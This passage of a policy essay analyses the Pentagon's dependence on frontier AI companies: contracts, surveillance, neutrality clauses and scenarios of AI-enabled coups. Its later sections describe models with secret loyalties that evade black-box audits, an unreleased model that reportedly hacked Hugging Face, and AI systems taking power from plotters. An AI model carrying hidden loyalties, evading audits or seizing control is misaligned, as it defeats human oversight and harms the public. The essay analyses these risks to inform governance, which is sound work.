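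Congress created these agreements in 1989 as an experiment, to attract universities and other partners that did not normally work with the military. Toh and Ayoub report that spending through them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The agreements are exempt from many of the rules that guard against overcharging and from the legal requirements to promote competition. About half go to groups of companies that bid together, and the public records do not always name every member or show how the members divide the money. The Pentagon used these agreements with the four AI developers in July 2025, and Hegseth has made them one of two default ways to buy software.

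A supplier's remedies also tend to come too late to prevent misuse. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a supplier that thinks the government is breaking an ordinary contract usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. The act does not cover other transaction agreements, so a supplier with one of those has only the remedies it negotiated. If an intelligence analyst runs a search that the contract forbids, the supplier first has to find out, which Anthropic could not have done with Claude Gov. Even if the supplier then wins the dispute, the people whose records the analyst searched would probably get nothing, because they are not parties to the contract. The supplier could cancel the contract, but that would not undo the search.

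Tillipman acknowledges that the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the government regardless of any contract. Weak contract terms therefore matter mainly where the law permits something it arguably should not. People who trust elected officials more than companies may even be glad that suppliers cannot easily enforce their own rules. There is no publicly documented case of the Pentagon breaking one of these agreements in its use of AI, but the Pentagon and the supplier would be the first to know of one and would have little reason to announce it.

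### What a lawsuit revealed about the contracts

The public knows the terms of these agreements mostly from what the companies choose to publish. The main exception is a set of more than 400 pages released under the Freedom of Information Act after The Intercept sued the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these documents, which cover the July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later amendments to them.

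Many of the pages are heavily redacted. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list, but officials blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, a section called "System Oversight" is fully redacted. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. This doesn't prove that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

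In March, Tillipman could not determine what type of contract OpenAI's classified deal was. The version in the released papers amends the 2025 agreement, which was an other transaction agreement, so the classified deal is probably one too.

The legible parts of the contracts show that the companies agreed to do much more than deliver software. All four agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, take part in simulated crises, and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, data for testing their models, and the Pentagon's plans for using AI. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. Under OpenAI's February amendment, its engineers can work inside the military and "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations.

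Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have favoured risks that suit them, such as an arms race. A company that helps to write the Pentagon's AI strategy might steer it towards what it sells, and one that sees the military's plans early has an advantage over competitors. The contracts are better evidence for the argument's fourth step than most lobbying figures, but they record only what the companies promised to do, not whether the Pentagon took their advice. An army buying an unfamiliar technology also has good reason to consult the people who make it.

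A company can work closely with the military on design and still not know how the military uses the result. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

One clause is still in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract calls for "Mission Models" that "have minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days afterwards said the document was not final. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and the company rejected it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with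 OpenAI.

Neither had produced the final version when The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, published its report. The February amendment contains a section with the same heading, but its text is redacted. OpenAI may well be telling the truth, but outsiders cannot check what the Pentagon got. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, which fits Hegseth's January memo.

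The usual defence of this secrecy is that publication would help an enemy, which is plainly true of some details. A foreign intelligence service could learn a good deal from a list of the tasks the Pentagon wants AI to perform. It is harder to see why an entire oversight section has to be secret. The lawsuit shows that the courts provide some access, but it came more than a year after the companies signed the agreements.

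### Who checks the Pentagon

Congress can learn things that the public cannot, but the rules do not guarantee that it will. President Biden's 2024 memorandum requires national security agencies to keep a list of their high-impact uses of AI, but does not require them to show it to Congress. Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards for a year and renew the waiver indefinitely. The Trump administration was still deciding how to revise the memorandum when Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026.

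Toh and Ayoub call the result a "triple black box". The phrase extends the "double black box" of Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, who used it to describe the use of hard-to-explain AI in secret national security work. Toh and Ayoub add the supplier's trade secrets as a third layer. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed some surveillance contracts from public databases.

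Suppliers can also withhold information from the Pentagon. In 2022 its Silicon Valley office reviewed how well its AI contractors were following ethical guidelines, and found that the contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. It concluded that the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Since then Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons systems, and the Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to design a way of testing such models. A buyer that cannot test a product has to rely on the seller's claims about it, and spending figures and contract terms do not capture this kind of dependence.

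The Pentagon sometimes catches problems itself. A September 2025 Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says the companies fixed the faults immediately.

Toh and Ayoub also give an example of harm to an individual. SKYNET, an American intelligence programme that searched phone records in Pakistan for people who behaved like terrorists, flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often travelled to areas where militants were active. The government put him on a watch list. SKYNET predates today's AI models, and no company pressed the government to use it. Still, secrecy makes such mistakes hard to correct, because people can't challenge judgements they don't know about.

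### Officials who can refuse

People inside government who might object to misuse are another safeguard, and Goodwin and Salem think AI weakens it in two ways. The first is by changing how agencies make policy. To issue a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them, and career officials do much of the work. As AI takes over more decisions, policy comes to depend on how the software is configured. Agencies settle that mainly through purchasing, where political appointees have more control and the public has less say.

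The second is that AI may replace the career officials. Goodwin and Salem recall that a civil servant's disclosure first drew attention to the withholding of military aid from Ukraine, which led to President Trump's first impeachment. A program doing that official's work would not have made the disclosure unless someone had designed it to.

An essay republished by Talking Points Memo argues more generally that democracies are hard to subvert because many people would have to go along with it. An officer can refuse an unlawful order, an engineer can decline to build something, and an analyst can call a journalist. The essay adds that keeping a human in charge of each decision is not enough to preserve this safeguard, because a government that wants obedience only has to get by with fewer people and choose them for their loyalty.

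A little arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. If each of *n* people who know about an abuse has a chance *p* of reporting it, and they decide independently, then

chance that at least one reports it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 87 percent if 100 people know, and about 10 percent if five do. The small teams that ran targeting with Maven in Army exercises give an idea of how far staff numbers could fall.

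The formula overstates how much a large staff protects against abuse, because colleagues share loyalties and fears and do not decide independently. Large staffs did not prevent the National Security Agency's bulk surveillance or the CIA's torture of terrorism suspects. But an insider, Edward Snowden, told the public about the surveillance.

AI might also make abuses easier to catch, because software can keep a complete record of what it did and who asked for it, though this helps only if someone independent reads the record. Officers are still legally required to refuse unlawful orders, and courts can still hear cases. So far, the loss of human checks on abuse is a forecast. The Pentagon has cut staff, but nobody has shown that an abuse went unreported because AI had replaced the person who would have reported it.

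### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The evidence of harm is strongest for surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private records. Since a 2015 change in the law, federal agencies are also not supposed to collect data on Americans in bulk. But some agencies get round this by buying the data, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). Phone apps and web browsers record where people go and what they read. Data brokers collect these records and sell them, mainly to advertisers but also to police forces and federal agencies.

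At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the bureau buys commercially available information and that it had "led to some valuable intelligence". He would not promise to stop buying Americans' location data. In 2023 his predecessor had indicated that the FBI had backed away from location data that came from advertising. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has also bought smartphone location data. There are no federal limits on what the government may do with commercially available data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

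Until recently the cost of analysing so much data gave people some protection. Location records usually come without names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every working day at another is not hard to match to its owner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst paid $60 an hour needs an hour to identify one person and summarise their movements, contacts and reading. Doing this for a million people would cost $60 million and occupy 500 analysts for a year. If an AI model did it for five cents a person, the cost would be

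1,000,000 × $0.05 = $50,000.

Amodei warned that AI could automatically assemble "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". An agency with that ability would no longer need a reason to pick one person over another for surveillance.

The number of mistakes also grows with scale. Suppose the agency is looking for 100 dangerous people among the million, and its model finds all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list would include about 10,000 innocent people, who would make up 99 percent of the names.

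This kind of analysis seems to have been central to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Claude for the "collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", according to a New York Times report quoted in Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*. The Spokesman-Review reported that Senator Ron Wyden afterwards asked Anthropic and three competitors whether they forbid government customers from using their products to analyse such data.

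Emil Michael replied for the Pentagon that law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, also thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for that purpose, given the restrictions in American law. Both can be right if analysing purchased data does not count as surveillance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that the official assurances rest on that assumption, so the disagreement is more about what counts as surveillance than about what the Pentagon wanted to do.

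Nobody has shown publicly that an agency used a frontier model to profile Americans on this scale, but there is better evidence of misuse in a related programme. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and officials can then search for those Americans by name. Common Dreams' *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's finding that officials made such searches for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials could do this with an ordinary database, but AI would let them read and summarise the results much faster.

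Some of the bodies meant to catch such abuses have stopped working. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed all three Democrats on the independent board that reviews surveillance programmes soon after he returned to office, and that the FBI closed its internal office for auditing Section 702 searches in 2025. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) describes a sharp rise in 2025 in warrantless searches involving journalists and political and religious groups. The FBI has told a court that it holds 39,650 pages that may concern breaches of Section 702's safeguards, and it planned to release the first 128 in August.

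Congress has pushed back on surveillance more than critics might have predicted. It let Section 702 expire in June 2026 after members of both parties objected to renewing it without a warrant requirement, and the law had still not been renewed on 20 August, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that the terrorist threat had never been higher and that losing the law made his department's work "significantly more difficult", though he conceded that it had other ways to get what it needed.

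The government's defenders can fairly say that elected lawmakers still set the balance between security and privacy. This argument is stronger for Section 702, which Congress must renew periodically, than for data the government buys. About 130 civil society groups asked Congress in March to restrict these purchases, but no law expires if Congress does nothing, so it has less reason to act.

None of this shows AI companies using their power against citizens. In the best-known case, the government wanted to analyse Americans' data and the company refused. A willing supplier would make surveillance cheaper, but so would an open-weight model that the government ran itself. This is the strongest evidence for Rozenshtein's view that the danger comes from the executive.

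### From the military to the police

Chen and colleagues described another route, in which the military tests a tool that its maker then sells to the police. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, is the obvious agency to check for this. Mother Jones reports that ICE is spending hundreds of millions of dollars on new surveillance technology and that its agents have collected biometric data from activists. KIOS reports that ICE has had contracts for tools that use phone location data, including one it signed with Penlink last year. ICE also uses facial recognition and licence-plate records, and its targets include immigrants, protesters and people who film its agents.

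This is documented surveillance of people who may be doing nothing illegal, but there is little sign that the tools began in the military. The location data comes from the advertising industry. Early in 2026 ICE asked companies what "commercial Big Data and Ad Tech" they could offer its investigators. The armed forces buy from the same market. The Coast Guard, which is both a military service and a law enforcement agency, has bought a tool for analysing social media. On this evidence, ICE and the military are buying similar products, and neither clearly got the technology from the other.

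That doesn't rule out the path Chen and colleagues describe. A company that sells to both armies and police forces can reuse what it learned from one when it builds for the other, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Proving it would require tracing a product from military funding to a later police contract, which is difficult when both contracts are partly secret.

### The "unbiased AI" clauses

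Governments can also affect freedom by influencing what AI models tell people. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be accurate and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One example of the bias the order objects to is a model that changed the race of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

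The budget office turned the order into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, and to let staff report answers that break the principles. If a supplier refuses to correct a problem, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the supplier must then pay the cost of removing its model. The budget office exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The Pentagon has since issued guidance for its own contracts, which gives a supplier 15 business days to respond to a complaint about an answer, according to MeriTalk.

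The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "responsible AI". In 2020 the phrase referred to principles on ethical and lawful use. In the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, it refers to models that are free of "ideological 'tuning'" and have no usage limits beyond the law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a standard contract clause for civilian agencies. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), combined the neutrality rules with a right to use a model for any lawful purpose. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA did not follow the normal rulemaking process and left little time for comment. Companies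 objected strongly, and in June GSA published a much milder version. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the two versions.

| | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| What the government may use the model for | "any lawful Government purpose" | the purposes set out in the contract |
| Foreign models | banned | allowed in part, but contractors must use American ones as much as possible |
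| Neutrality | no favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | no favouring "ideological dogmas" |
| If a model breaks the principles | supplier pays removal costs if the contract ends, with no set chance to fix the problem first | supplier pays up to a limit, and only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice |

The first draft is a good example of what worries Goodwin and Salem, since officials tried to set policy for most of the government through a purchasing clause. The second draft qualifies their argument, because the agency allowed about seven weeks for comments and held a public hearing, so purchasing can be fairly open when officials choose. But much of the early pushback came from industry, and the June changes that Crowell & Moring highlights mostly protect contractors, whose interests differ from those of citizens who rely on a federal agency's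 chatbot.

Few people would object to the first principle, since a buyer can reasonably want accurate answers. The second is more troubling because the order defines ideology by naming ideas from one side of American politics, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Scholars disagree about how far these explain inequality, and a model's fair summary of the evidence might still provoke a complaint. An official would then decide whether the answer was dogma. A cautious supplier might train its model to avoid the subject, and if it sold the same model to the public, they would get evasive answers too.

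To avoid this, suppliers can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, or satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. Federal sales are too small a share of most developers' revenue to justify changing a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But after what happened to Anthropic, companies may fear consequences beyond losing a contract.

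So far, no supplier is publicly known to have lost a contract under these clauses or to have changed its model's answers because of them, but the clauses give the government legal power over the companies. A court might strike down a clause that punished a company for its opinions, as Judge Lin did with the wider measures against Anthropic, though judges generally give the government more freedom in choosing what to buy. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. A later administration could keep the clauses and apply them to a different list of dogmas.

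## The extreme case: taking political control with advanced AI

Citizens can vote out a government that spies on them or overpays its suppliers. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a state and keep it, so that citizens could no longer vote them out. Nobody has yet seized a government this way. The concern is based on reasoning about future AI systems, which would have to do far more than the ones armed forces use today.

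*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) sets three conditions for the extreme case: AI gives one person or a small group great power, they use it to disempower most people, and their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can effectively contest or reverse it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A president who misuses surveillance does serious harm, but a court or a successor can stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because people would have no chance to recover.

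### Why a coup needs people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the argument in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, who works at the Forethought Institute, discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how coups work without AI. Someone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the ministries running and the rest of the army to stand aside, and any of them can refuse. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. But in some countries a few battalions have taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene, so plotters may not need many supporters if they meet little resistance.

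Davidson and colleagues think AI could change this under three conditions: it can replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, whoever trains it can decide whom it obeys, and a few people have the strongest systems to themselves.

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Small Wars Journal (2026) applies this point to armies, arguing that states that wanted mass infantry had to offer ordinary people rights and a say in politics, while a state that fights with uncrewed swarms no longer has to. But the Soviet Union raised enormous conscript armies and gave its soldiers very little say. Needing people's cooperation probably limits what a ruler can do, but it doesn't make a country free.

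Armed forces have started to need fewer people for some tasks. Vision of Humanity describes a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. This falls far short of showing that one person could hold a capital city, and people still have to arm and repair the drones.

AI differs from soldiers most in its loyalty. A soldier has a conscience and a family in the country, while a model's behaviour comes largely from its training. A government could openly train military AI to obey the head of state, even when the orders are illegal. Or someone could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve its buyer while covertly advancing another person's interests. But developers could also train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript.

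The most dangerous kind of secret loyalty, in which a model schemes persistently for a hidden master, is still hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, but thought they might gain them soon. Simpler versions are possible now. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testers mostly missed a hidden loyalty in small open-weight models when they could only question the models, while checks of the training data found it. A government that buys a finished model may never see the training data, so it would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty. There is no public evidence that an AI company has built one into a model it sells.

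Exclusive access matters because AI can also help people stop a coup. If courts, newspapers and loyal army units had models as good as the plotters', they could look for signs of a plot and plan a response. A company's leaders would therefore need a large lead in AI over everyone else, though a head of government might not, because he already commands the armed forces.

### Gaining power by accident or on purpose

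*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI companies, or the people who control their systems, could end up with a government's power. In the unintended version, a government comes to rely on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations, and political power shifts to whoever controls it. A company that began by advising officials might end up making decisions that elected institutions used to make. In the deliberate version, a small group uses AI to stage a coup.

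The unintended version is the extreme case of Chen and colleagues' five-step argument. It may also be harder to resist than a coup, because it could happen without anyone breaking the law.

80,000 Hours illustrates such a takeover with an invented company, Apex AI, that wins three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal fails. In this story, the AI systems secretly favour Apex. If they didn't, officials would simply be getting advice from a company with an obvious interest in the outcome, and they could ask someone else.

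*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it corrected its dependence on Claude by moving to other suppliers within months. The unintended version therefore requires a much deeper dependence. Stead and Hobbs suggest this could happen if advanced AI became essential to the functioning of a society, or if the alternatives to it disappeared.

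Changes in where governments get their money could also weaken the means of correction. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work more and pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax. Countries that live off oil are a rough comparison, and they include both authoritarian Saudi Arabia and democratic Norway. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so strong institutions may survive such a change, though Norwegians kept their jobs, unlike many people in the AI scenario.

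### How a company's leaders might do it

Stix and colleagues imagine a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next model. Combining their scenario with the mechanisms in *AI-Enabled Coups* gives roughly four stages, each of which depends on assumptions that may be false.

1. The company uses AI to automate its own research and pulls far ahead. This assumes that automated research keeps producing large gains and that competitors cannot soon match them.
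2. The small group keeps the strongest system for itself and begins to use it for its own ends, perhaps without having set out to. This assumes that the board, other employees and the government do not notice, or do not act.
3. The group gains control of military systems, through hidden loyalties in the models it supplies or by hacking. This assumes that armed forces have put AI in charge of enough weapons to matter, and that their testing and security fail.
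4. The group takes power before anyone can organise resistance. This assumes that the remaining soldiers and officials cannot stop it, and that it can run the country afterwards.

Stix and colleagues give a calculation for the first stage. Researchers have estimated that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that they need a third of the computing power to reach the same result. Suppose that automated research raised this to nine times a year. The time *t*, in years, that the company would need for what used to be a year's progress is given by

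9ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ½.

A year's progress would take six months. This is a large advantage, but smaller than the jump from three to nine might suggest. Because the gain would come from better software, there might be no new data centres for outsiders to notice.

The likelihood of the whole scenario is very hard to estimate. If each of the four stages has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. At 80 percent per stage it is about 41 percent, and at 20 percent per stage it is about 0.16 percent. Reasonable people could defend any of these inputs, because there are no past cases to estimate them from. There are also other routes to the same result, which would raise its overall probability.

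### How a head of government might do it

An elected leader starts with lawful command of the armed forces and a large budget for AI. The leader could replace soldiers, police officers and civil servants with AI systems a few at a time, and justify each step as a way to save money or lives. After losing an election, the leader could order the systems to keep the government in power.

This scenario also depends on several assumptions. The legislature has to pay for the replacements, or at least not stop them. Either the government or its suppliers have to train the models to obey the leader regardless of the law. The systems then have to carry out an openly unlawful order. And the people still in uniform have to be too few, or too badly placed, to refuse effectively.

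Stead and Hobbs explain why the change would matter even in existing dictatorships. Rulers have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a challenge. A ruler with loyal AI would need them less. Company leaders likewise depend on boards and senior executives.

The Pentagon's recent demands have some bearing on the assumption about obedience. It has asked suppliers to allow any lawful use, which by definition excludes a coup. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the Pentagon also proposed contract wording calling for models with minimal refusal rates. If a model rarely refuses, whoever gives the order judges whether it is lawful. That may be reasonable for a model that summarises reports, but much less so for one that controls weapons.

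The leader's route seems more plausible than the company's because it doesn't require a secret lead over other developers or any hacking. It is also the danger Rozenshtein described, taken to the point where elections no longer matter. But an American president would have to get past Congress, the courts and the state governments while the armed forces were still mostly human.

### What companies kept to themselves in 2026

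In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and so hard to control that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. In one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years.

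The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might prevent criminals from misusing them, but it would create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Some insiders would keep the most capable AI inside the companies and let customers benefit through products. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so an internal model can cause harm outside the company.

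Mills's report supports the assumption that a company can have much stronger AI than its customers, including the government. It gives no sign that anyone at either company wants political power. A plot to take power would also depend on obedience, so a model that its own developers struggle to control is not an obvious tool for it.

A few days later there was a clearer example of what such models can give their owners. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, had consulted it on what to disclose, and would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not present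 in newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which both companies plan to adopt for their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Earlier that week, the National Security Agency had urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same change, according to the Czech public television (ČT24) report *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. AI companies also held talks with the government that week about coordinated oversight of AI.

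Before the two companies reported the flaws, they had information that any intelligence service would want, and the government seems to have learned of it from them. Outsiders cannot tell how long that period lasted because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. In the coup scenario, a company would have kept such a finding secret. That these two reported theirs is reassuring about their conduct, but less so about the safeguards, because the outcome depended heavily on the companies' choices. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* raises the same worry about access to the strongest models, since whichever company builds the best one decides who may use it, without clear rules or democratic accountability. The essay predicts that governments, corporations and political factions will target the companies as a result.

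Telling the government also gave the executive branch knowledge that most of the public still lacks. The National Security Agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons to exploit a weakness in encryption as well as to fix it. The disclosure may therefore do little to reassure people who worry mainly about a president taking control. There is no evidence that the agency has used the weaknesses against anyone.

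### Would anything stop them?

Competition between AI companies is probably the best protection against a coup by one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither could have kept such knowledge to itself for long. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

A small lead could still grow. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and AI then doubles A's speed while B continues as before. After a year, A has made two years' worth of progress and B one, so B is 15 months behind at its old pace. But if B gets the same boost as soon as it reaches the level at which A got it, B stays three months behind, though three months now cover twice as much progress. Whether A pulls far ahead therefore depends on whether B can get the same boost soon after. A government that merged the leading companies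 into one national project, as happens in the 80,000 Hours story, would remove the protection that a close rival provides.

Governments also have physical force. An AI company has no army, and its models run in data centres that the police can enter and power companies can disconnect. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how quickly a government can act against a company that openly defies it. But plotters would presumably avoid open defiance until late, by which time the government's own systems might depend on them. Physical force also offers no protection if the plotter is the head of government.

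Employees are another obstacle. A company's plot would have to escape the notice of engineers who understand the models and can talk to journalists. More than two dozen people did talk for Mills's article, which is good evidence that secrets are hard to keep at these companies today. Both 80,000 Hours and Stix and colleagues reply that the companies are trying to automate much of their employees' work. If they succeed, fewer people will be in a position to notice a plot. Automating the work of officials and officers would likewise leave fewer people who might refuse a president's orders.

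The law forbids all of this, but it works only if people enforce it. Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and regulators have to understand what a company is doing before they can intervene. Stix and colleagues argue that a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than regulators could investigate them. Still, employees and soldiers who believe in the law can refuse to break it before any court gets involved, so the law would keep some force as long as there were people to obey it.

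Slow military adoption of autonomous systems gives some protection for now. According to Palladium's *War by Other Means*, full autonomy has only just begun to affect military strategy. Most systems in Ukraine need a constant wireless link, which the enemy can jam, and both sides now fly some drones on fibre-optic cables that limit their range. Both sides have also killed people with fully autonomous drones, and a long war gives each a reason to deploy more of them before they have proved safe. Offices have adopted AI faster than armies have, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. A military coup would need large numbers of autonomous weapons, but a gradual takeover might need little more than officials who have stopped checking the advice they get from AI.

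Plotters would also have to trust their AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power* on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anyone who tried such a coup would make it very easy for the AI to take power, because the plotters would have few people left to control it. Many copies of a model might also fail to work together, as human conspirators often do. These risks might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway and could lose control of the country to the AI.

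## Ways to reduce the dependence or limit its effects

Proposals for dealing with the state's dependence on AI companies range from buying from more suppliers to nationalising the developers. Most would weaken at least one step of the argument, but several would do so by giving the executive branch more power. People who fear the companies may welcome that, but those who share Rozenshtein's worry about the presidency will not.

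### Buying from more suppliers

Buying from several suppliers weakens the second step, that AI companies are hard to replace, and so takes away much of their bargaining power. After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. It has to pay to connect and approve each extra model, and its staff have to learn to use more than one. The House version of the 2027 defence policy bill might lower the cost of adding models. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, it would create a framework for approving and deploying AI models on the Pentagon's platforms more quickly. If officials could approve a new model in weeks, existing suppliers could no longer rely on slow approvals to keep competitors out. However, faster approval might also mean less careful testing.

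Several suppliers offer less protection than their number suggests if they all run on the same cloud or platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two models has a 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If both run on one cloud that has a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing both becomes

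0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2 percent,

which is about nine times as high. Adding a third model on the same cloud would reduce this only to about 2 percent. The Pentagon would gain more from a second cloud or a second platform, but that is also the more expensive kind of duplication.

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal for Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, suggests borrowing rules from the regulation of railways and other utilities. One such rule, *structural separation*, bars a company that owns essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that rely on it. The United States once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company, for example, could overcharge rival coal companies or refuse to carry their coal. A similar rule for AI would keep chip makers, cloud providers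 and model developers under separate ownership.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar plan, under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Google and Amazon would presumably have to give up part of their business. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would also need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. This would give Congress a great deal of power over the companies, but a company whose charter was about to expire would have a strong incentive to spend more on lobbying and campaigns. Jayapal has not introduced the plan as a bill, and it does not yet define an AI company.

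Sitaraman and Pascal would also require chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. A cloud company could then no longer cut off a customer because it disliked their politics. But the rule might stop a developer from turning down the Pentagon, unless the rule allowed usage policies that apply to every customer.

### Data rights and replaceable models

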